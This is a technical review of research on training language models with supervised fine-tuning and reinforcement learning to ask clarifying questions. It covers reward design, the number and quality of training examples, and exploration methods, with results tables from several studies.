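The first part rewards the number of new facts, |Δ|, up to a cap. The second part looks ahead by sampling *K* ways the conversation could continue through the graph. For each continuation, it takes *F*₁, a score for how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, and subtracts a penalty λ for each of the *L*ₖ further questions. A question that reveals nothing gets the average lookahead value of its state minus λ, because it wastes a turn.

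The researchers then standardise the rewards within each state to get an advantage *A*, as in GRPO, and train the policy to maximise the average of

$$\exp(A/\beta)\,\log \pi_\theta(\text{question} \mid \text{conversation so far})$$

over the proposed questions, where β controls how strongly the training prefers the better ones. In the laptop example, let α be 0.1, λ be 0.05 and β be 1, and suppose that every productive branch ends with all three facts known.

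| Proposed question | New facts | Reward | Advantage | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What's your budget, and will you carry it around?" | 2 | 1.15 | +1.37 | 3.93 |
| "What will you use it for?" | 1 | 1.03 | +0.04 | 1.05 |
| "Is it for video editing?" | 1 | 1.03 | +0.04 | 1.05 |
| "Do you prefer a particular brand?" | 0 | 0.88 | −1.46 | 0.23 |

The weights are never negative, so the policy learns to imitate even the question about the brand, though only slightly. GRPO would have made this question less likely. The objective is a weighted imitation of the stronger model's questions, although Zhang and colleagues write that the method does not distil that model. Because of this imitation, the method works for a behaviour that the policy hardly ever shows. All the exploration takes place before training, and the policy doesn't have to sample any questions itself.

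They also trained the same starting model, Qwen3.5-27B, with plain SFT on the best conversations in the graph, which shows how much the ranking adds.

| Measure | Starting model | Plain SFT | DialogGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when the goal is unclear | 1.6% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Asks when most details are missing too | 2.0% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Asks when the request is complete | 1.6% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
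| Hidden facts per question, most details missing | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Coverage of the user's needs, most details missing | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. When the goal was unclear, plain SFT raised the rate of asking questions by about 80 points, and the ranking added another 6.4. The ranking mattered somewhat more for the quality of the questions, mainly because of the lookahead. Without the lookahead, coverage on the vaguest requests fell from 0.67 to 0.60, below plain SFT.

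Both versions mostly learned when to answer directly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the advantage, which they say suppresses asking when no question would reveal much. That seems unlikely, because plain SFT uses no advantage and shows almost the same restraint. The two rates, 6.4% and 5.2%, differ by three requests out of 250. Standardising within each state also removes any difference between a state where all the questions are good and one where they are all poor. The model more likely learned restraint from examples that showed it when to stop asking, or kept its original tendency to answer.

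The model asked much less often on kinds of requests it had not trained on. On ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a factual question set, its rate of asking rose only from 1.1% to 16.3%. Gemma3-27B, trained in the same way, reached 34.4%. On simulated bookings, Qwen's success rate rose from 11.4% to 24.7%.

Most of the effort goes into preparing the data. Filtering reduced more than 100,000 requests to about 5,000 suitable ones. Strong models then listed the facts in each request, proposed questions, played the user and extracted what the replies revealed. Training needed no simulated user and ran on a single machine with eight H200 processors.

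### Questions that depend on knowing the answer

In the table of proposed laptop questions, "What will you use it for?" and "Is it for video editing?" receive the same reward because both reveal the buyer's intended use. But only someone who already knew about the video editing would have reason to ask about it specifically. Unlike GLM-5.1, the policy that learns from it doesn't have this information.

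Let *c* be the visible conversation, *k* the hidden facts and *q* a question. The stronger model chooses questions from *P*(*q* | *c*, *k*). The policy sees only *c*, so the closest it can come to imitating them is the average over everything the user might want:

$$P(q \mid c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\,P(q \mid c, k)$$

If a laptop has four equally common uses and the stronger model's question always names the right one, the answer in the examples is always yes. A policy that imitates these examples names a use at random and gets a no three times out of four. The open question provides 2 bits of information on average, while the guess provides only 0.81.

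The simulated user does little to prevent this. Under its rules, it reveals a fact whenever a question matches it, even if the question already contains the answer. In one published conversation, a user asks the trained model about short-term stocks for the next Monday. After two useful questions about the user's aim and appetite for risk, the model asks, "Are you an individual retail investor?" The user says yes, but little in the model's final advice depends on that answer. The model may just be making a sensible guess, since most people who ask a chatbot about stocks are private investors. One conversation is also not evidence of a general problem.

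Questions sampled from the model itself are safer, because the model writes them without access to the hidden facts. But the filter uses those facts, directly or through the ideal answer, and keeping only the best conversation favours lucky guesses. Suppose five of ten conversations ask the open question and the other five each independently guess one of the four uses. A correct guess scores slightly higher than the open question because it confirms a more exact detail. At least one of the five guesses is right 76% of the time, so the filter usually keeps a guess, even though most guesses fail. Weighting every conversation by its reward, as Mukherjee and colleagues do, avoids this bias. If the open question earns 0.9, a correct guess 1 and a wrong guess 0, guesses get about 22% of the total weight.

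Questions added afterwards carry the same risk as questions written by the stronger model. GPT-4o-mini has access to the final answer when it edits DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and in Q-priming the student has access to the teacher's private information when it writes its question.

Hiding the answer from the question writer would prevent the leak, but it would also make useful questions harder to find. Researchers could instead let the writer see the answer and then test each question on several users who might have made the same request. "What will you use it for?" would do well with every buyer, while "Is it for video editing?" would do well with only one. None of these studies selected questions this way, although Andukuri and colleagues had suitable data, since each of their training requests came from 50 different users.

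## What the examples must show, and how many are needed

Developers must decide what their example conversations should contain and how many to use. The most careful experiments on this question involve puzzles, mathematics and code. They use examples to teach reasoning habits that a model can carry out alone, such as checking a result. This makes them only indirect evidence about clarifying questions, which depend on a user's reply. A few smaller studies of dialogue help show where the findings don't apply to conversation.

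### Two models and a number game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores and received the same training with PPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, learns from sampled attempts. After 250 updates, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

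The researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four habits in the models' reasoning: *verification* (checking an intermediate result), *backtracking* (abandoning an approach that isn't working), *subgoal setting* (breaking the problem into steps) and *backward chaining* (working back from the target). Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. Llama hardly showed them at any point.

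Llama's failure was probably not due to too short a run. Each update used 256 puzzles with four attempts at each, for a total of about 256,000 attempts over the run, 16 times the number of conversations in the run by Cook and colleagues. A larger model might have failed too, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 also backtracked little.

Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues tested the explanation by giving the models the habits. For each of several datasets, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt 1,200 puzzles using only certain habits, and they used 1,000 of the results for SFT. Five of the seven main datasets contained backtracking, either alone, with one of the other three habits, or with all three. The other two were controls, one with empty reasoning and one with as many placeholder tokens as there were tokens in the examples with all four habits.

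After SFT on the datasets with backtracking, reinforcement learning improved both models substantially, and Llama matched or exceeded the original Qwen. After SFT on the control datasets, Llama stayed at roughly 30 to 35%, so longer output alone did not help. The empty examples harmed Qwen, which stopped showing the useful behaviors it already had.

Claude's solutions were often wrong, so the researchers also made a version of the dataset with all four habits that contained only wrong solutions. Llama did just as well after training on it. This makes sense if the examples only have to get the model to try the habits, because the reward in the next stage depends on getting the correct answer.

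When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning then made backtracking and verification more frequent, and subgoal setting and backward chaining rarer. But each of the last two persisted when the examples combined it with backtracking alone. A developer can therefore include several habits in the examples and let training strengthen some and weaken others, but a habit's persistence is weak evidence that it helps, because it may only have appeared in the same successful attempts as backtracking. The experiment also can't show whether verification would have been enough by itself, because all five datasets included backtracking.

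These examples were all Countdown puzzles, so Gandhi and colleagues tried a more general source. The habits were rare in 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text. The researchers picked out OpenWebMath documents that contained the habits and had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite each as a question, a train of thought and an answer. They also made a control set of the same size, 8.3 million tokens, from documents with little sign of the habits. Llama learned Countdown about as well as Qwen after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after pretraining on the control set. The researchers explicitly asked for the habits when they had the first set rewritten, so some may have come from the larger Qwen model rather than from the web. Even so, the habits carried over from general mathematics to Countdown, which the texts were not about.

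### Which errors matter

Examples can reach wrong answers and still work, but their reasoning must address the problem they are paired with. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that on most of their eight kinds of puzzle, reasoning that led to wrong answers prepared a model for reinforcement learning about as well as correct reasoning did. When they shuffled good examples so that each puzzle came with the solution to a different one, later training almost completely failed, because the model had learned that its reasoning need not relate to the question.

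They also varied how often the reasoning backtracked. A program solved the puzzles and inserted a chosen number of false starts into each solution, and the models then went through SFT and reinforcement learning. These are the final accuracies for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Puzzle | No false starts | One | Two (five for Sudoku) | Three (ten for Sudoku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, a pattern puzzle | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
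| Countdown | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Sudoku | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |

One false start was also best on Countdown for the two other models in the study, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.2-3B, while having no false starts was best on Arc-1D. The Sudoku results are less reliable because the two scores of zero suggest that some training runs collapsed, and the larger Qwen model scored 20.8% and 28.0% with the same two datasets. Still, adding more false starts clearly did not always help. If the same holds for conversation, examples with three questions each would be a poor starting point for requests that usually lack one fact.

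Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how bad the examples can be. They trained OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on school maths problems, with errors inserted into between 0% and 100% of the worked solutions. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. After SFT alone, accuracy was 43.6% with correct examples and 13.8% when every example contained an error. Running GRPO after SFT raised accuracy to about 60% in both cases, while GRPO without SFT reached 35.0%.

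Eight three-line examples led to 69.3% even when their sums were false, such as 655 + 115 = 26, but to only 60.9% when the sums were correct. False sums are unlikely to work better than correct ones, so much of that difference is probably chance. But nearly all the sets of 8 to 256 short examples did better than thousands of full solutions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

This result differs from the placeholder control on Countdown, where examples with the right form and no content did nothing, because the two models lacked different things. OLMo mostly lacked the format. GRPO alone left its reasoning badly formatted, and the checker accepted an answer only after a particular marker. Llama could write an answer in the right place but did not search for one. The examples have to supply whatever the model lacks, but they can be wrong about things the reward will correct.

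If the model lacks nothing important, examples may not help. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), the researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a search agent on 600 of its own successful runs. After reinforcement learning, it did worse than the same agent without SFT, although its training was more stable.

### Rearranging a model's own attempts

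Gandhi and colleagues used a stronger model to write their examples. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) made theirs from attempts by the model they were going to train, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model tried each Countdown puzzle 64 times, 16 times with each of four prompts. It then judged whether each attempt was right, and the researchers kept only the accurate judgements.

To build an example, they took between one and five correct attempts and a smaller number of wrong ones, and shuffled them so that a correct attempt always came last. They put a judgement of each attempt after it, and a linking phrase between attempts, such as "My previous answer was incorrect. I will now try again." The text looks like one long solution by a model that checks its work and tries again, although the attempts were independent.

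Unlike filtering, this can supply a habit that no complete sample shows, as long as the parts exist.

The researchers used three-number puzzles for SFT and for GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers. They then tested the model on puzzles with four to six numbers and compared their method with other ways of preparing the model.

| Examples used for SFT | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
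|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| The model's own correct solutions | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| Solutions by GPT-4o-mini, imitating ten by Claude | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | 11.7% | 21.2% |
| SkillFactory's rearranged attempts | 2.8% | 25.1% |

SFT on the model's own correct solutions made it perform worse than no SFT. Those solutions seldom contained a retry, so the model was trained to do what it already did. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions started GRPO far ahead, but the model trained on rearranged attempts overtook it during GRPO.

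The rearranged examples demonstrate checking and retrying, but not how to do either well. After SFT, the model copies both clumsily and solves few extra puzzles. GRPO then rewards the attempts in which a check catches a mistake, and the model gets better at checking and retrying. The score before GRPO reflects only how well the model does them at that point. Proactive Interactive Reasoning followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling after SFT and then rising well above its original level.

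The advantage over DeepSeek-R1's solutions did not hold on every task. R1's solutions gave better results on puzzles with six numbers (17.0% against 13.9%), and the two methods were about equal when averaged over all the study's tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods had similar scores on Countdown, but R1's solutions did better on other tasks (70.1% against 54.1%). A stronger model's solutions contain knowledge as well as habits, and knowledge helps on a wider range of tasks.

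Average accuracy on the other tasks fell from 32.0% to 24.1% when the examples no longer had to end with a correct attempt or contain more correct attempts than wrong ones. On puzzles with four numbers, the model also gave 10.7 answers per puzzle instead of 2.3, because it had learned to retry without learning to stop. In a conversation, a model with the same fault would keep asking questions after it knew enough to answer.

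### How many examples, and for how long

Habits need few examples. In a separate experiment on harder maths and science problems, Sprague and colleagues got an average of 42.1% after reinforcement learning with 1,000 rearranged examples and 40.6% with 10,000. When the examples came from a stronger model, QwQ, the average was 33.5% with 1,000 and 42.5% with 10,000. One explanation is that 1,000 examples were enough to teach the habit, while the model could keep learning from QwQ's knowledge with more examples.

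*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) found a similar split in dialogues where a model has to work out what an ambiguous expression refers to and can ask questions first. SFT on 150 dialogues was enough for the model to decide almost perfectly whether to ask, with an F1 of 0.978 (F1 combines the share of its questions that were needed with the share of needed questions it asked). But its accuracy on dialogues that required two or more questions was only 35.4%, rising to 70.8% with 11,035 training dialogues and 86.5% with 29,635.

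A model needs more examples to learn an unfamiliar format, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues needed 4,000. So a few hundred to a few thousand examples is a reasonable first guess for teaching a model to ask clarifying questions. The developer can then measure how often the finetuned model asks them.

Adding more examples to be safe can hurt training. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) reports that a small set of examples helped models follow instructions they usually ignored, but too many made the later reinforcement learning less effective. But in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), which studies emotion recognition, more examples improved the model both before and after reinforcement learning.

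Going through the same examples many times is riskier than adding new ones. SFT makes the example texts more likely at the expense of everything else, and with repetition the model's attempts become more alike. GRPO then gets more groups with equal rewards, which teach it nothing. When attempts succeed with probability *p*, this happens in groups of eight with probability

$$(1-p)^8 + p^8$$

which exceeds one half when *p* is below 8.3%. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, derive this threshold and show what can happen below it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 5,000 examples for between 1 and 5.8 epochs (passes through the examples), then gave each version the same 400 updates of GRPO.

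| Epochs of SFT | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 in a fuller test after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

The version with the most SFT was the best before GRPO and the worst afterwards. In one run its success rate had fallen to 2% by update 200, and at that rate about 85% of groups would contain only failures. On the fuller test, the damage looks smaller and about two epochs works better than one. The effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 35 to 41% of problems before GRPO, far above the threshold, and extra SFT did not harm it.

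Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to low *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Other studies fit this explanation. *E3-TIR* (2026) grouped similar attempts and found fewer distinct groups late in training when the model had started with SFT. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a model prepared with a gentler form of SFT kept more entropy and improved slowly at first, but finished ahead of one prepared with ordinary SFT. *POPE* (2026) reports a similar loss of entropy on hard maths problems.

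However, entropy is only useful if it comes from sensible alternatives. Aphale and Liu also tried label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. It gave the highest pass@1 before GRPO (0.600), but its best pass@10 during GRPO was the lowest (0.214). Choosing different examples may be a better way to keep a model exploring. In *ASTER* (2026), examples in which the model used its tools many times kept entropy higher than four other starting points did.

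Too little SFT can fail as well. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning collapsed when it started after 1 epoch of SFT or after 16, but not after 8. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), however, a model learning to navigate screens did best after reinforcement learning if it had only one epoch of SFT, although it started with a lower reward than versions with up to five. The best number of epochs evidently differs between projects, since it depends on the learning rate, the number of examples and how much the model has to learn.

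Clarifying questions give another reason to stop early. In the two-action model, learning is as slow when the language model asks 99% of the time as when it asks 1%. If SFT makes the model ask about nearly everything, teaching it to answer clear requests directly will take as long as teaching a model to ask from scratch. So the examples should include requests that the model answers directly.

### Why the score after finetuning misleads

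Developers often start reinforcement learning from the version of a model that scored highest during SFT. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU hours. For Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score after reinforcement learning on seven maths benchmarks. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, repeating the examples kept raising the SFT score for up to four epochs, but the final score stopped improving after two. Training on short examples also raised the SFT score quickly, but it led to worse final results than training on randomly chosen ones.

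Two versions of a hypothetical model that recommends laptops show how this can happen. The first always guesses, and is right for 40% of requests. The second has just gone through SFT on rough examples. It guesses for half of requests and is right for 30% of those. For the other half it asks a question, but succeeds only 45% of the time because it often ignores the reply. Its overall score is 37.5%, so a developer choosing by score would discard it. But reinforcement learning can make it ask more often and use the replies better, while the first version can only get better at guessing.

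Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 predicted final scores better than the ordinary SFT score did. It ranked versions of Llama almost in the order of their final scores, with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the SFT score. In the laptop example, if the first version always makes the same guess for a given request, it still solves only 40% of requests after 64 attempts at each. The second version solves nearly every request at least once if its successes are spread evenly over requests.

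The measure can miss failures. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, pass@64 before GRPO barely differed between the versions, ranging from 0.897 to 0.932, so it would not have predicted the failure. A correlation of 0.75 also means the SFT score is informative. Misra and colleagues found practically no correlation, but most of their final scores were so close together that there was little variation to predict.

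In one interactive task, the model that began reinforcement learning with higher accuracy also finished with higher accuracy. *MedAction* (2026) trains models to diagnose patients over several turns. Choosing examples by the quality of individual turns, rather than by whether the final diagnosis was right, raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy after SFT from 0.49 to 0.53. After reinforcement learning, its accuracy was 0.69 instead of 0.66. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the advantage shrank from 0.03 to 0.01.

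An easy alternative to any single score is to watch what the model does. *HaPRL* (2026), which studies an agent that searches images, found that versions with lower training loss often got stuck in loops. Instead of relying on loss, the researchers ran each version on 20 new prompts and checked how often it answered, whether it pointed to valid parts of the image, and how long its replies were. The equivalent for clarifying questions would be to run each version with the user simulator and count how often it asks, how often the simulator's reply adds information, and how often the final answer uses that information.

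### From reasoning habits to questions

The Countdown results should carry over to asking questions. A chat model that rarely asks is much like Llama, which rarely backtracked, and a modest number of examples can change that. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) supports this in a dialogue study, where a model learns to ask probing questions that bring out hidden disagreements between collaborators. Reinforcement learning alone barely raised F1 from 28.0%, while SFT alone reached 38.1% and the two together reached 51.8%.

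The tolerance for bad examples probably carries over less well. In that study, omitting the step that filtered the examples resulted in a final F1 of only 43.8%. A Countdown solution with a wrong answer can still contain good backtracking, because the habit and the answer are separate. But a clarifying question is useful mostly because of its content. "Do you prefer a particular brand?" has the same form as a question about budget, but a model that learns to ask it may use its turn on something that doesn't matter.

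The value of a question also depends on the user. A model playing Countdown can check by itself that 8 × 35 is too high, but a model that asks what a laptop is for gains nothing unless the user gives an informative reply and the model then uses it. The examples by Chen, Jiang and colleagues failed on the second point. Tests on fixed transcripts can miss this kind of fault. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to question users before it writes a research report. SFT produced better clarifying questions than GRPO by an offline measure, but in live conversations it discovered less of what users wanted, and the reports were worse.

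One remedy would be to write the examples in pairs. For example, two buyers ask for a laptop, and the model asks each what they will use it for. One says video editing, the other says taking notes, and the model recommends a different machine to each. The two conversations are identical up to the buyer's answer, so a model can learn to reproduce both recommendations only by using that answer.

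## Getting the behaviour tried without example conversations

Example conversations take work to produce, and developers can only write them for strategies they already have in mind. Developers can instead try to make a rare behaviour appear in the rollouts during reinforcement learning, by rewarding variety, giving instructions, supplying part of a solution or adding easier tasks. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from maths, code and robotics, so most of what follows about conversation is inference.

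### Different words, same strategy

The simplest way to get variety is to add randomness, either by raising the sampling temperature or by adding an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. If a model asks a question 2% of the time and its first word determines whether it does, a temperature of 1.5 raises the rate to about 7%. But that temperature also applies to every later word, and a long reply made of slightly unlikely words soon stops making sense.

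*POPE* tested an entropy bonus on maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training, while entropy grew out of control early in the run and never recovered. *POPE* also tested rewarding the model for at least one success in *k* attempts, which worked worse as *k* increased. That reward is also zero when every attempt fails.

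This kind of randomness can miss actions that a task requires. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), a phone-control agent had to create a note as a .txt file, which required opening a drop-down menu. Across 16 ordinary samples, the agent tapped slightly different points around the file name and never opened the menu. Similarly, a chat model that recommends a laptop in eight different phrasings explores very little, because it uses the same strategy each time.

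Strategy-guided exploration makes the model write a short strategy before each action. It samples the strategy at a high temperature and the action at a lower one, so the strategies vary but the actions stay competent. After a failed attempt, the model sometimes has to criticise the failed strategy and propose another. On a set of hard coding problems, the starting model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training with strategy-guided exploration, the model solved 73% on single attempts, compared with 64% for the best competing method, so it must have solved some problems that the starting model never did. On new coding problems it scored 29.2%, compared with 22.0% for GRPO.

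In conversation, the model might write "suggest something in each price range" as its strategy in one rollout and "find out what the laptop is for" in another. Chat models rarely open a reply with a question, but they may plan to ask one fairly often. The model doesn't have to be told that asking is an option, but it must be capable of thinking of it. In the coding experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters gained almost nothing from the method. Writing a strategy before every reply also delays responses once the model is in use.

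### A bonus for unusual replies

A reward for variety works better if it measures meaning rather than wording. Tuyls and colleagues measure it with the model's own hidden states, the vectors of numbers that it computes as it processes a text. They average the last layer's vectors over a response and compress the result to 512 numbers, which gives a vector *h*ᵢ for response *i*. In a group of *k* responses, the reward becomes

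$$r_i + \beta\, h_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{k} h_j h_j^\top$$

where *r*ᵢ is the ordinary reward, β sets the size of the bonus and λ is a constant that keeps Σ invertible. The matrix Σ records which directions the group's vectors already cover. A response earns a large bonus if its vector points in a direction that few others share.

In a group of eight replies to the laptop request, seven might be recommendations with the same vector, of length 1, and the eighth a question whose vector is at right angles to theirs. With λ = 0.1, each recommendation gets a bonus of 1/7.1, or 0.14, and the question gets 1/1.1, or 0.91, both multiplied by β. If all eight conversations fail, ordinary GRPO gives no learning signal. With the bonus, the question gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only success. Even a tiny β has this effect, because GRPO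 divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

A reply in the wrong language would get the same boost. The bonus also stops favouring questions once half the replies contain one, and above half it favours direct answers. So the bonus can get a behaviour tried, but the task reward has to determine whether the behaviour is kept.

After training with the bonus, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solved as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO-trained version did in 256. Its responses were less likely under the original model than GRPO's were, which suggests that it was doing more than repeating the original model's most likely responses. The bonus helped mainly when the model had many attempts and slightly hurt performance when it had few, which matters for a chatbot because its user sees only one reply. A developer might therefore use the bonus early in training and then remove it.

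Tuyls and colleagues also used the measure without any training, to choose which of many sampled responses to check. Strong models nearly always benefited, but Qwen-2.5-0.5B gained nothing or got worse. The measure also worked poorly with high-temperature sampling, probably because incoherent text also scores as novel.

### Telling the model to try it

When developers know which behaviour they want, they can request it in the training prompt. A single instruction was enough to make Qwen3.5-27B ask questions often, but a model trained with the instruction may learn to ask them only when told to.

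One solution, from robotics, is to reword the command. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) tested this on robot policies that take a written command and camera images as input. When told to "close the microwave", one robot kept picking up a mug, probably because its earlier training included putting a similar mug in a microwave. A second model used the robot's failures to rewrite the command. "Push on the microwave door until it shuts" worked some of the time before any further training. The reward still depended on the original task, so a rewritten command could be ungrammatical or inaccurate as long as it got the door closed.

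Training then mixes the rewritten commands with the original, and uses the original more often as the robot gets better at following it. Each attempt also updates the policy under both commands. For an action *a*, an observation *o*, the original command *p*₀ and the rewritten command *p*, the update works on the average

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \pi(a \mid o, p_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \pi(a \mid o, p)$$

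Averaging the logarithms matters when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a question has a probability of 40% with an instruction and 2% without it. If the update used the logarithm of the average probability, 95% of its weight would fall on the prompt with the instruction, where the question is already more likely. Averaging the logarithms gives each prompt half the weight.

On one object-handling task, the rewritten commands produced a success rate of 4.3% before training and 77.7% after 120 training steps, while the success rate with ordinary random actions stayed at zero. On another task, both methods started at zero, but the one using rewritten commands still reached 81.8%, perhaps because the robot was learning related tasks at the same time. Random paraphrases of the commands worked no better than random actions, so the benefit came from diagnosing failures rather than varying the wording.

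The method helped language models less. On programming problems, models learned faster with it at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning produced better results by the end. On maths problems, it had a modest early advantage, but the two methods ended with similar results.

Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, designed a similar method for language models. They chose five general instructions for maths problems, along the lines of asking what symmetry the problem has. In each group of eight attempts, five get one instruction each and three get only the problem. Reinforcement learning trains the model on all eight, and a second part of the objective trains it to reproduce the correct attempts without seeing the instruction.

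With Qwen3-1.7B, this raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks to 25.6%, from 24.4% with ordinary training. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.6 to 1.6 points. Without the second part, accuracy was 24.8%, too close to ordinary training to count as a gain. In a single run, copying wrong attempts as well as correct ones gave clearly worse results than ordinary training.

The method did not help Qwen3-4B, which scored 34.5% with it and 36.1% without. Dilkes and colleagues explained this by testing the instructions on the untrained models. With 256 attempts per problem, the instructions raised the share of problems solved from 51.2% to 54.4% for the smaller model, but lowered it from 63.3% to 55.8% for Qwen3-4B. Developers can make this comparison before paying for a training run.

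Giving each rollout its own instruction has an advantage over listing every option in one prompt, because a model given the whole list can ignore most of it and follow its usual pattern (*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, 2026).

In three rollouts of each group of eight, a developer could add an instruction to ask clarifying questions. If the model asks 40% of the time with the instruction and 2% without it, about 80% of groups will contain a question, up from 15%, and most of those groups will also contain direct answers to compare it with. However, the instruction also makes the model ask about requests that are already complete. Those conversations can still succeed, so training on every successful conversation would teach the model to ask needless questions. To prevent this, the developer has to penalize the extra turn in the reward or set the filter to favour the shorter of two successful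 conversations.

### Giving part of the solution

A hint can help when the model fails no matter how it approaches the task. *POPE* (privileged on-policy exploration) gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution and tells it to continue from there. The researchers looked for the shortest beginning that led to at least one success. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without hints, but never trained it to reproduce the hint itself.

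What the model learns with the hint can carry over to attempts without it. Suppose a problem needs an insight that the model has in one attempt in 100, followed by a calculation that it completes one time in 50, so only one attempt in 5,000 succeeds. If the hint supplies the insight, the model can practise the calculation until it succeeds 80% of the time. One attempt in 125 then succeeds without the hint, and reinforcement learning can start to reward the insight as well.

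This works only if the model recognises when its own reasoning has reached the same point as the hint. The researchers think backtracking helps because a model that restates and reconsiders the hint passes through lines of reasoning it could also reach without the hint. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, as their explanation predicts.

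The table shows results on the 256 hard training problems.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the hint and the model's own continuation | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% |
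| Same, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning did fairly well on these problems, so the starting rates were evidently very low rather than zero. Hints mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. They also helped on problems outside the training set. On the 2025 HMMT, another mathematics competition, single-attempt accuracy was 37.8% with hints and 31.0% without.

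SFT failed because human solutions don't resemble the model's own reasoning. When the model trained on them many times, it memorised them and stopped exploring. When the researchers stopped SFT early, the model could not reliably write in either the human style or its own. Reinforcement learning after SFT made hardly any more problems solvable than reinforcement learning alone. This is consistent with the Countdown experiments, because SFT there taught general habits that reinforcement learning could then improve, while here it taught finished solutions in an unfamiliar style.

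Adding easy problems did almost as much damage. The researchers attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of a policy to improve fastest where it already earns reward, which slows its progress elsewhere. In a test with just two problems, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one much more than a related one did. Hints prevented most of the damage by letting the policy earn reward early on the hard problems too. Easy problems were still useful for other purposes, since 1,000 of them raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 49.6% to 61.9%.

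Clear requests could act like easy problems in conversation. Training on them rewards direct answers from the first update, which might make the model ask even fewer of its already rare questions when a request is incomplete. A developer could guard against this by starting with mostly incomplete requests and adding clear ones once the model asks questions regularly.

Hints need adapting, because a hint that tells the model the buyer edits video removes the reason to ask. It would be better to start some rollouts partway through a conversation, after a useful question and the user's reply. The model could then practise using the answer, which would make its own questions more valuable. In the two-action model this raises *D* but doesn't change the starting rate, so it would work best combined with an instruction.

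### Using hints before reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues use hints to produce training examples instead. They show the model the first 80% of a human solution and ask it to solve the problem from the beginning in its own way. They then remove the hint and use the correct solutions for SFT, along with those the model found without hints.

Given 64 attempts at each of 4,428 olympiad problems, the model solved 68.6% without hints and 70.8% with them. It solved 5.85% of the problems only with hints and 3.61% only without them. Some of each group is probably due to luck, so hints likely made fewer than 5.85% of the problems newly solvable.

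| Preparation before reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 60.5% | 39.8% |
| SFT on unaided correct solutions | 68.3% | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| SFT on unaided and hinted correct solutions | 70.0% | 61.6% | 40.3% |

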